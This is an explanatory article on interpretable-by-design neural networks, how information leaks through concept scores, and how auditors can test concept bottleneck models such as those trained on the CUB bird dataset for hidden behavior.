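# Information leakage in interpretable-by-design models: how to audit them for hidden behavior

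## Four kinds of readable model and what an auditor sees in each

An interpretable-by-design model lets a person see from its structure how an input leads to an output, without a separate explanation method. Four families of neural network are designed this way. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts named concepts, such as "bone spur", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. A prototype network compares patches of an image with stored patches from its training images. A neural additive model adds up one learned curve per input feature, and a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) passes its inputs through several layers of such curves. Researchers have built these models to grade arthritis from x-rays, identify birds, score borrowers and predict deaths in intensive care.

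A model's output can depend on information that its readable structure doesn't show. The number labeled "bone spur" may also encode information about the patient's age or the x-ray machine, and a later layer may use it. An auditor has to find out whether the visible parts account for the model's decisions. The difficulty depends on which parts are visible, and this varies considerably among the four families.

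### The case for building models this way

The best-known argument for such models is computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Users often explain a black box with a second model that imitates it. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the black box on every input would be equal to it, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the person relying on it cannot tell which ones.

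Two models can also give similar outputs for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. The linear model may have produced similar scores in a different way.

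Rudin's alternative for high-stakes decisions is a model "constrained in model form", for instance by sparsity or additivity, so that it needs no separate explanation. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. With that many inputs, if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys contain an error. Rudin acknowledges drawbacks to simple models: finding the best short rule list is computationally hard, domain experts have to help decide what counts as readable, and a vendor cannot easily charge for a model that fits on a card. But Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for structured data with meaningful features, and says she has never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete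 black box.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives another reason why readable models need not be less accurate. When outcomes are noisy, as in predicting crime or equipment failure, many different models fit about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Vision and language problems are less noisy (an image of a chair always contains a chair), and very complex networks dominate them.

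In recent comparisons, readable models performed only slightly worse than their competitors, even on tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC (a measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model. A predictor rebuilt from the black box's explanations reached 0.895, so on those datasets the explanations captured nearly as much of the task as the readable model did. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), a compact model nearly matched three competitors while using 14 to 28 times fewer fitted components. Gaps this small will seldom decide the choice of model by themselves.

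The more important condition in Rudin's argument is faithfulness, which requires the readable description to be the whole computation. A three-rule list clearly meets this condition, but a neural network with some readable parts may not.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the model's prediction as

ŷ = f(g(x)).

The encoder g maps the input x to a list of concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the head f maps those scores to the label. In one example, x is a knee x-ray. The encoder scores ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the head turns the scores into a grade of arthritis severity. The other example uses CUB, a set of 11,788 bird photographs. Its concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing color, and the label is one of 200 species.

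The input affects the output only through the scores, so a user can correct the model by changing them. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is an image artifact, she can overwrite its score and see how the predicted grade changes. Koh and colleagues call this an intervention. It changes a number inside the model and doesn't show what would happen if a surgeon removed a real bone spur.

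They train the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits the encoder to the annotated concepts and, separately, fits the head to those same true annotations, so that the head meets the encoder's imperfect output only at test time. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the head to the encoder's predictions. Joint training fits both together by minimizing, over all training examples,

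L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

Here L_Y is the error on the label y, L_C is the error on concept j, and λ is the weight on the concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network trained only to predict the label. As λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. On the bird task, the independent and sequential models misclassified about 24% of test images, the joint model 19.9%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. The joint model's average concept error was 3.1%, against 3.4% for the other two bottleneck models. Its four-point gain in species accuracy might come from slightly better concepts or from something else that joint training put into the concept scores, and an auditor cannot tell which from the average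 concept error.

How much an auditor can read depends on the type of concept scores and the structure of the head. In Koh and colleagues' sequential and joint bird models, the head receives soft concept scores, which are real numbers expressing degrees of confidence, rather than hard scores rounded to present or absent. The head is a single linear layer, so each concept has one visible weight per species. The knee models use a small three-layer network instead, which an auditor can probe by changing concept values but cannot interpret by reading its weights.

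Later designs loosen the bottleneck further. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives a general form in which each concept has a vector, and a scoring function reduces that vector to the number a user sees. The concept embedding model (CEM) works this way, and its head receives the vectors. Other variants add a side channel, a path from input to label that bypasses the named concepts.

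### Prototype networks

A prototype network explains a decision by pointing to similar cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the standard version, ProtoPNet, and also tried it on the CUB birds. An encoder turns each photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, one per patch of the image. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, and each prototype pⱼ is a vector of the same kind. For every prototype the network finds the closest patch z in the new image and computes a similarity score,

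sⱼ = max over z of log[(‖z − pⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖z − pⱼ‖² + ε)],

where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when patch and prototype coincide. The score is high when the distance is small and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A linear layer then multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

Chen and colleagues follow one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow through the network. Its best match with a prototype of a clay-colored sparrow's head scores 3.954, and its best match with a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head scores 1.447. Training starts with each prototype having a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. With these weights, the two scores alone would give the clay-colored sparrow 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 ≈ 3.23 and Brewer's sparrow 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 ≈ −0.53.

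The training procedure gives each prototype a picture by replacing its vector with that of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) words part of the resulting explanation as "its head looks like that prototypical head from a clay-colored sparrow". An auditor can inspect the two patches, their similarity score and the weight. But the encoder determines how close the patches' vectors are, and they may be close for a reason that a person comparing the pictures would not guess.

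### Neural additive models

Additive models drop the encoder. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, take a statistical form that is decades old,

link(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K),

and make each fₖ a small neural network whose only input is the feature xₖ. E[y] is the expected outcome, β is a baseline, and the link function converts between the outcome's scale and the scale of the sum (from probability to log-odds, for example). The learned curve fₖ is a shape function. Plotting it shows how much each value of that feature adds to or subtracts from the prediction, whatever the values of the other features.

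One of their example models predicts credit scores. For a high-scoring applicant, the curve for credit history adds a lot to the total because the history is long. For a low-scoring applicant, the curves for number of trades and installment burden lower the total. Anyone with the plots can look up the contributions and add them to reproduce the prediction, so Agarwal and colleagues call the graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes. An auditor can't reproduce a prediction this way from the picture of a sparrow's head.

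The restriction makes the model somewhat less accurate when features interact, because a sum of one-feature curves cannot represent interactions. On the credit data, the additive model's typical error was 3.49 points, compared with 3.32 for an unrestricted network. On California house prices, it was 0.562 compared with 0.492. Linear regression did far worse on both (4.34 and 0.728).

### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

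An ordinary neural network has a fixed nonlinear function at each node and adjustable weights on the connections, or edges, between nodes. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, put an adjustable function on every edge and let the nodes do nothing but add. The value of node j in layer l + 1 is

x(l+1, j) = Σᵢ φ(l, j, i)(x(l, i)),

where φ(l, j, i) is the learned one-variable function on the edge from node i to node j. Each function combines a fixed smooth curve with a spline, a curve assembled from short polynomial pieces whose coefficients the training adjusts.

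The design takes its name from a theorem of Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold: addition and continuous functions of one variable are enough to build any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain. Liu and colleagues illustrate the construction with

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)).

A KAN with four inputs, a layer of two nodes, a layer of one node and one output can compute this formula in the same steps a person would. The first edges square the inputs, and the two nodes add the squares in pairs. The next two edges take the sines of those sums, a node adds the sines, and the last edge applies the exponential. The network has eleven edges, four of them flat at zero, and someone who plotted all eleven curves could recover the formula.

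A KAN with one layer and one output node is an additive model. In a deeper KAN, the horizontal axis of each first-layer plot is a named feature, but in the second layer it is a sum of first-layer curves and has no name unless the auditor can supply one. Liu and colleagues warn that the one-variable functions guaranteed by the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem can be non-smooth or even fractal. They rely on extra layers and on the regularity of most practical problems to avoid this.

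### Opaque encoders and exposed functions

CBMs and prototype networks share a layout, which *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes in a single notation: an encoder produces an internal representation, a second step turns it into a vector of concepts or prototype similarities, and a classification layer turns that vector into a label. Only the vector and what follows it are readable. The encoder is an ordinary deep network, as opaque as any black box (Koh and colleagues used Inception-v3 for the birds; Chen and colleagues used VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models). An auditor can check exactly what the classification layer does with a bone-spur score of 0.8, but has to test the encoder to find out what that score represents, because the architecture doesn't determine it.

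Additive models and KANs have no such closed part. An auditor can plot every function, but the number and shape of the plots make them hard to audit. In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) built a language model with KAN layers and about 10 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They could reconstruct all 884,736 of its edge functions, and 87.8% of them were clearly nonlinear. An auditor viewing one curve per second without stopping would need about ten days to see each one once, and would still have to work out what the functions do in combination.

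Even a few exact curves can mislead. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) points out that adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged. Centering the curves removes that ambiguity, but others remain when features are correlated, and Zhang and colleagues urge restraint in calling such models interpretable. The curves describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but that doesn't establish which feature deserves the credit.

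The two pairs of architectures roughly match a distinction in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). A CBM has a semantic constraint, because its designers fix the meanings of certain parts in advance. Other designs have a structural constraint, such as sparsity or modularity, and leave the meanings for people to discover. The survey uses "interpretable-by-design" only for the structural kind, though many writers use it for both. An auditor has to test whether assigned meanings are true, but a KAN may have none beyond the names of its inputs.

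### Leakage and hidden behavior

Leakage is the information a concept's score carries about the label or other concepts beyond what the concept's true value carries. Two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information, make this precise. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y on average. It is zero when X and Y are independent.

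Suppose a label records the result of two fair coin tosses, so its entropy is 2 bits, and the model's only named concept is "the first coin landed heads". The true concept determines only the first coin, so it shares 1 bit with the label. Suppose also that the encoder's concept score is 0.9 for heads-heads, 0.8 for heads-tails, 0.2 for tails-heads and 0.1 for tails-tails. Rounding these scores gives 100% concept accuracy. But the unrounded scores identify all four outcomes, so they share 2 bits with the label, and the extra bit is leakage.

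In Espinosa Zarlenga's notation, a representation Ĉᵢ of concept Cᵢ leaks information about the label when I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), and about another concept when the same inequality holds with that concept in place of Y. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) uses a single quantity for all the concepts together, I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c). This is how much the scores reduce uncertainty about the label when the true concepts are already known. For the coins, it is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Real scores are continuous and numerous, so auditors can only estimate these quantities.

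Leakage usually arises without anyone intending it. Training rewards whatever lowers the label error, and soft scores can encode more than one fact. The amount of leakage may be large. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) reached only about 37% accuracy from the annotated bird concepts themselves, whereas the reported accuracy of published concept models is over 70%.

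Hidden behavior is a dependence of the output on the input that someone reading the model's interpretable parts would not discover. It can be accidental. Rudin describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's body. It can also be deliberate. Baniecki and Biecek showed that an attacker can plant such a dependence in a prototype network. Models without concepts can also have hidden behavior, for example as a narrow spike in one of a KAN's many curves.

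In a CBM without a side channel, the input can affect the output only through the concept scores. If those scores held only the true values of the concepts, the word "portable" could have no influence of its own. With leakage, the scores also carry other information, so the word may shift the bone-spur score from 0.81 to 0.86. A person would still see the same bone spur, but the head would receive a different number, which it may or may not use. A leak therefore makes hidden behavior possible but doesn't prove it exists.

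A low leakage figure also doesn't rule out hidden behavior, because mutual information is an average over the data. A marking that appears in one image out of 10,000 has an entropy of about 0.0015 bits. Its mutual information with any score can't be higher than that, even if the marking reverses the decision every time it appears.

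## How a concept score comes to carry more than its concept

In the coin-toss example, the true concept carried one of the label's two bits, and the score carried both. A score can reveal the label even when the true concept carries no information about it.

Take a concept that is independent of a balanced yes-or-no label, so that the label is 1 half the time whether the concept is present or absent. Suppose the encoder produces these scores:

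| True concept | Label | Score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | 0.3 | Absent |
| Absent | 1 | 0.4 | Absent |
| Present | 0 | 0.6 | Present |
| Present | 1 | 0.7 | Present |

Concept accuracy is 100%. The score carries all 1 bit of information about the label, even though the true concept carries none. A nonlinear head can predict every label correctly by mapping 0.4 and 0.7 to label 1 and 0.3 and 0.6 to label 0. A linear head on this score alone gets at most three of the four cases right, because it has a single cutoff and the labels run 0, 1, 0, 1 as the score rises.

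That limit disappears if the linear head has a second score. The four scores follow the rule s = 0.3 + 0.3c + 0.1y, where c is the concept and y the label, which rearranges to y = 10s − 3c − 3. If the concept list includes a near-synonym whose score equals c, a linear head with weights of 10 and −3 recovers the label exactly. An auditor who reads those weights would wrongly conclude that the concept is evidence for the label and its near-synonym is evidence against it.

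### Why an encoder produces such scores

An encoder typically ends by taking a weighted sum of features and passing it through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The sum reflects how far the input lies from the surface that separates "present" from "absent". The sigmoid preserves the order of these sums, so inputs on the same side of the surface but at different distances get different scores. If distance varies with the label, the score also varies with the label.

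Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a dataset with this property. Its points form four clusters in a plane, centered at (−1, −2), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The concept is present in the upper two clusters, and the label runs 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top. They trained the encoder on the concept alone. For the head, they used a classifier that looks up the three nearest training scores, because it finds any usable pattern without further training. Averaged over 20 runs, it predicted the label with 85.6% accuracy from the soft scores and 49.5% from the rounded ones. Accuracy with soft scores ranged from 64% to 96%, so the amount of leakage varied widely between training runs.

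The usual training objective does not prevent this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that the concept loss requires each score to predict its concept but does not limit what else the score encodes. In their notation, training raises I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ), the information the representation of concept j has about that concept, but no term lowers I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information it has about the input beyond the concept. In the worst case, a representation could encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

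### One concept at a time on knee x-rays

Researchers first noticed the problem in jointly trained models, where the label error also shapes the encoder. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used the arthritis task of Koh and colleagues, with 36,369 x-rays and the same λ = 1, but reduced the bottleneck to a single concept. They repeated this for each of the ten concepts and compared the models with an "oracle", a head that receives the concept's true value. If the score carried only its concept, no model should do much better than the oracle.

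| Source of the concept value | Error with one concept (range over the ten) | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True value (oracle) | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

For each of the ten concepts, the joint model beat the oracle. One of the two least informative concepts, with an oracle error of 0.80, gave the best single-concept joint model, with an error of 0.44. That model did almost as well as the joint model with all ten concepts, so its one score must have carried a lot of information about arthritis severity beyond the concept it was named for.

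Sequential models also beat the oracle on nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues treat these results as similar to the oracle's. The small gains might come from leakage, or they might reflect finer measurement of the concept itself, since the annotations use a few ordered grades and the score is continuous. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only method that meets the original aims of concept bottleneck models.

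They also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. On the bird photographs, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird in both joint and independent models. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks.

### Digit parity without joint training

Joint training is not the only cause of leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that fitting the encoder before anyone chooses a label does not solve the problem. Their task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using only two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test data and balanced the odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a head given only their correct values could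 do no better than guess.

They trained the encoder on the concepts alone, froze it, and then trained a head on its scores. The head reached 69% accuracy. The geometry described above explains this result. The correlation with the direction in which the images vary most was −0.72 for the "is 4" scores and −0.67 for the "is 5" scores. Position along that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test without threes and fours and got 67.3% accuracy from soft scores and 50.5% from rounded ones.

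Concept scores can leak information even when the concepts are meaningless. Mahinpei and colleagues cut the space of images with random planes and called each side of a plane a "concept". With one such concept, the true values predicted parity with 55.8% accuracy and the soft scores with 59.2%. With 100 concepts, the figures were 78.3% and 92.4%, against 99% for a network that saw the pixels. The 14-point gap between the soft scores and the true values is leakage, but the 78.3% is not, because it comes from the true values of the concepts. A long concept list therefore gives an encoder more ways to pass on information about the input, even if every concept is irrelevant.

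Predicted concepts can be more useful than true ones for predicting the label. On a small synthetic dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues found that three true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. Their encoder's concept predictions were only 87.0% accurate, yet a head trained on its scores predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy. Adding a sigmoid to the encoder's output compressed the scores, and label accuracy fell to 89.5%. The sigmoid changed how much information leaked, though a description of the concepts would not normally mention it.

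Soft scores can also have an advantage that isn't suspicious in this way. In another dataset that Lockhart and colleagues built, the concept is impossible to determine for points with label 0 and obvious for points with label 1. A score near 0.5 therefore predicts label 0 because it correctly reflects uncertainty about the concept. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy, while rounded scores gave 51.9%. This gap fits the definition of leakage because the uncertainty isn't part of the concept's true value, but a reader can see the uncertainty by looking at the scores.

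### A missing concept and two failed repairs

Mahinpei and colleagues also studied what happens when the concept list omits something the label depends on. They drew three independent numbers and defined three concepts, one for whether each number is positive. The label was 1 if at least two of the numbers were positive. They trained a model jointly with only the first two concepts in its bottleneck.

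When two concepts are both positive or both negative, their true values determine the label. Otherwise, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative. A model given only those true values can therefore reach an AUC of at most 0.875, and a network trained on them did. The jointly trained model reached 0.999 with the same two concepts. Each of its two scores predicted its own concept with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but also predicted the missing third concept with an AUC of about 0.75. Because the three concepts were independent, a score that carried information only about its own concept would have predicted the third with an AUC of 0.5.

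An obvious fix is to add an unlabeled node to the bottleneck for the missing concept. Researchers tried this with a model that had two labeled nodes, hoping that the third node would represent the missing concept and the other two would no longer carry information about it. The new node predicted the missing concept with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4 across training runs. Part of that spread may arise because an unlabeled node can represent a concept with its sign reversed, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. But the two labeled scores still predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69, so adding the node didn't stop the leakage.

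Another repair is to force the concept representations to be uncorrelated. Mahinpei and colleagues tested concept whitening, which does this, on images of the digits 1 to 6. The task was to recognize digits below 4. They assigned "is 1" and "is 2" to two dimensions of the representation and left "is 3" out. The trained model passed the method's own three purity checks, yet a small network given any single dimension could identify any of the three concepts with over 95% accuracy.

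The purity checks missed the leakage for two reasons. First, each dimension was a grid of values, and the checks looked at one summary number per grid, whereas the rest of the model could use every value. Second, two quantities can be uncorrelated even when one determines the other, as with x and x² when x is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. The leakage also distorted the weights an auditor would read. The concept "is 1" had a weight of 0.874 and "is 2" a weight of 0.056, though both matter equally to the task.

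### Four causes of leakage

In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) varied the conditions one at a time on three synthetic datasets, the CUB bird dataset and a set of skin-lesion images. They measured the results with scores based on mutual information and identified four main causes of leakage.

Weak concept supervision is the simplest cause of leakage. When λ, the weight on the concept loss, is small, training improves label accuracy at the expense of concept accuracy, and leakage is high. Raising λ reduces leakage, but only to a minimum above zero that depends on the type of model. Beyond about λ = 10 in the experiments, the task became hard to learn. At such settings, only three of five training runs on one synthetic dataset reached 90% label accuracy, and on another dataset leakage rose again. An auditor who learns that a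 developer used a high λ therefore can't assume that the scores are free of leakage.

A concept score has room for extra information when it can take more values than its concept needs. A true-or-false concept needs one bit, and a probability between 0 and 1 can hold more. A logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid turns into a probability, gives the encoder even more room. At their best setting, models that passed logits to the head leaked more than models that passed probabilities.

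Leakage tends to increase when a model's concepts leave out information the task needs. Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from each dataset, for example cutting the 112 bird attributes to 22, and compared the models at three levels of supervision. Leakage rose in 14 of 15 cases. In their medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, such as tumor grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in the grade score. A clinician who then corrects the grade also changes the hidden information about spread, and the recommendation may shift for a reason unrelated to grade.

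A misspecified head, one too simple for the true relation between concepts and label, has a similar effect even when no concept is missing. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear head can compute this from the true values. But suppose the encoder gives these scores:

| True concepts | Scores | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
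| One present | 0.95 and 0.45 | 1.40 | 1 |
| Both present | 0.55 and 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |

Every score rounds to the correct value, and a linear head that adds the two scores and compares the sum with 1.25 always predicts the label correctly. The encoder has done the nonlinear part of the computation, which the head could not do. The head's two equal positive weights suggest that each concept always counts in favor of the label, which is false when the other concept is present. In tests by Parisini and colleagues, making the label a nonlinear function of the concepts while keeping a linear head increased leakage in 7 of 9 cases, and strong concept supervision generally failed to compensate.

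A linear head is the easiest kind to read, but it may also push more of the reasoning into the encoder. A high leakage score can't be used to tell whether the cause is an incomplete concept list or an inadequate head, because both limit what the head can do with true concept values.

### Concept embedding models

Some designs widen the route on purpose, usually to keep accuracy high when the concept list is incomplete. The concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, computes two vectors for each concept from the input. The vector ĉᵢ⁺ represents the concept as present and ĉᵢ⁻ represents it as absent. A scoring function turns the pair into a probability p̂ᵢ, which the user sees, and the model mixes the vectors accordingly:

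ĉᵢ = p̂ᵢ ĉᵢ⁺ + (1 − p̂ᵢ) ĉᵢ⁻.

Parisini and colleagues used vectors of length 16. At that length, a model with 112 bird attributes passes 1,792 numbers to its head, while an ordinary CBM passes 112.

A user intervenes by changing the probability. If the model gives a concept a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that it is present, setting p̂ᵢ to 1 replaces the mixture with ĉᵢ⁺. But the encoder computed ĉᵢ⁺ from this image, so two birds can both have a displayed probability of exactly 1 for "black wings" while the head receives a different vector for each. Rounding the displayed score would remove the extra bit in the four-score example, but here it only selects one of the two vectors in the mixture and doesn't change what that vector contains.

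The concept loss acts on p̂ᵢ, not directly on the mixed vector, so the vector can carry any amount of other information as long as the pair still predicts the concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues consider this the design's advantage because it preserves accuracy when annotations are scarce. Parisini and colleagues consider it leakage built into the architecture. They point to the original results on the birds, where removing up to 90% of the concepts left label accuracy essentially unchanged. In their own tests, stronger concept supervision reduced leakage in the displayed probabilities but increased the information each vector held about other concepts.

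The training procedure can add a subtler problem. It randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with true values so that the model learns to respond to corrections. The head then often receives the vector that matches the concept's true state, so the encoder can improve predictions by putting more information about the label into that vector than into the one for the opposite state. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of five datasets, one synthetic and the other the CUB bird dataset. In a model with this defect, correcting a concept can improve the prediction by selecting the vector with more information about the label, even if the head makes little use of the concept.

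### Side channels

Espinosa Zarlenga writes a model with a side channel as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unconstrained representation of the input. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) describes models that add unlabeled concepts, models that add a residual stream, and models whose head receives the image as well as the concepts. Several researchers proposed these additions to fix leakage, reasoning that concept scores pick up extra information because the bottleneck is too small.

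Adding ψ(x) may reduce the pressure on the concept scores to carry extra information, but nothing in the formula requires the head to use ĉ. If ψ(x) contains enough information to predict the label, the model can work like an ordinary black box that also outputs accurate concepts. The spare node in the experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues also failed to keep extra information out of the labeled concept scores.

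Side channels also weaken interventions. When a radiologist changes "bone spur" from absent to present, ψ(x) stays the same and may still contain the evidence that led the model to its original answer. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, call an unconstrained residual an "inscrutable, leak-prone prediction pathway". They try to tie it to the concepts by modeling concepts and residual variables together as a multivariate Gaussian, so that correcting a concept also updates the residual variables that depend on it. For example, if a concept and a residual variable have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected residual by 1. On several tasks with incomplete concepts, they report better predictions than competing models and interventions that still work. However, correcting a concept doesn't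 change residual variables that are statistically independent of it, and the residual variables still have no names.

### A language model with a residual path

The largest test of a side channel so far is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, placed a concept module just before the layer that chooses the next piece of text, or token. The module splits the model's internal state h into three parts,

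h = k̂ + û + ε.

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for known concepts, û is the corresponding sum for concepts the model discovered without labels, and ε is the remainder. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model has about 33,000 known concepts and 100,000 discovered ones. The output layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from each of the three.

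The residual is defined as h − k̂ − û, so when the model keeps all of it, the three parts add up to exactly h and the module blocks nothing. Madsen and colleagues discourage reliance on the residual by randomly dropping it during training. They found that 87.6% of the absolute contributions came from concepts. This figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of the output depends on concepts that a person named in advance.

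The remaining 12.4% may also matter more than its size suggests. Suppose the concepts contribute 5.0 to one token's score and 4.9 to another's, and the residual contributes 0.5 and 0.8. The residual reverses the order, so the second token wins by 5.7 to 5.5, even though the residual supplies only about 12% of the total on average.

The known concepts can leak too. Madsen and colleagues note that training on text prediction can push the activations of known concepts to encode more than their labels, which they call concept leakage. To counter it, they feed in the true concept labels at a rate that falls from 100% to 50%, so the text-prediction loss can still act on the predicted activations for much of the training. They also penalize correlation between the known and discovered parts, arguing that a lack of correlation is the right kind of independence for dividing up the output of a linear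 layer. But as with concept whitening, uncorrelated representations don't necessarily carry separate information.

All four of their interpretability measures improved as they trained models with more computing power: concept detection, separation of the known and discovered parts, the share of the output that comes from concepts, and the match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes. None of them measures how much a known concept's activation reveals beyond the concept's true label, so they could improve even if the activations leak information as in the four-score example.

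## Finding out where a concept model's accuracy comes from

Auditors usually receive a concept model along with its label accuracy and concept accuracy. Both can be high even when the model's scores leak, so neither shows what the head relies on. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published an audit of the CUB bird benchmark that tries to trace the source of the label accuracy. They estimate how well the true concepts predict the species, test how much of a model's accuracy they can reproduce from its displayed scores, vary the design to find where the extra information enters, and check whether each score responds to the body part it names.

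### What the true concepts can predict

The auditor first trains a separate classifier to predict the label from the true concept values. Its accuracy is a reference for any model that is supposed to use only those concepts. For CUB, Saralajew and colleagues used the 112 concepts as a single crowd worker had marked them for each photograph. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees. The neural network did best, identifying the species in 37.5% of test images, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues reached about 76% to 80%.

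A model can exceed 37.5% without leakage, partly because the workers' mistakes lower the reference. Yes-or-no annotations also discard detail. Two birds may both have a "curved bill" although one bill curves much more, and an encoder that picks up the difference is still using the bill. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the center of a range. They don't say how wide it is, but they place results of 25% and 43% inside it, so only a large excess suggests leakage. They also warn that the figure applies only to CUB with these 112 concepts.

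A model may leak even when it scores below its reference. On the knee x-rays, the bottleneck models did much worse than a head given all ten true concepts, so this comparison would not have suggested leakage. Yet the tests with one concept at a time revealed heavy leakage.

### Labels that identify the species

The reference depends on which labels are treated as true. Most CUB models train on class-level labels, which Koh and colleagues created by majority vote. If more than half of the crow photographs are labeled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. Voting removes noise, but it also gives all images of a species the same list of 112 values. No two species share a list, so a classifier could identify the species from the list with 100% accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues therefore left class-level labels out of their reference.

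An encoder can recognize the species from any cue and output that species' concept list, which gives perfect concept accuracy without any evidence from the wing or the bill. Rounding the scores doesn't prevent this, because telling 200 species apart takes fewer than eight bits (log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6), and 112 yes-or-no values are more than enough. The leakage formula I(y; ĉ | c) doesn't detect it either. If c is the class-level list, it already determines the species, so the formula gives zero whatever the scores contain.

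Class-level labels agree with the per-image annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only the annotations that the workers were certain about gives 84%. Some disagreements arise because the bird's legs are hidden, its plumage differs from that of most of its species, or a worker marked tail concepts in a photograph that shows only the head. An encoder that reproduced the workers' annotations exactly would therefore score about 82% on class-level labels, but the CBM and CEM in the audit scored about 95%.

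Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get well above 82% only by inferring typical concepts from the species. This conclusion is slightly too strong, since an encoder that made fewer mistakes than the workers would also agree with the majority vote more often. But making fewer mistakes can't explain correct answers about parts that the photograph doesn't show.

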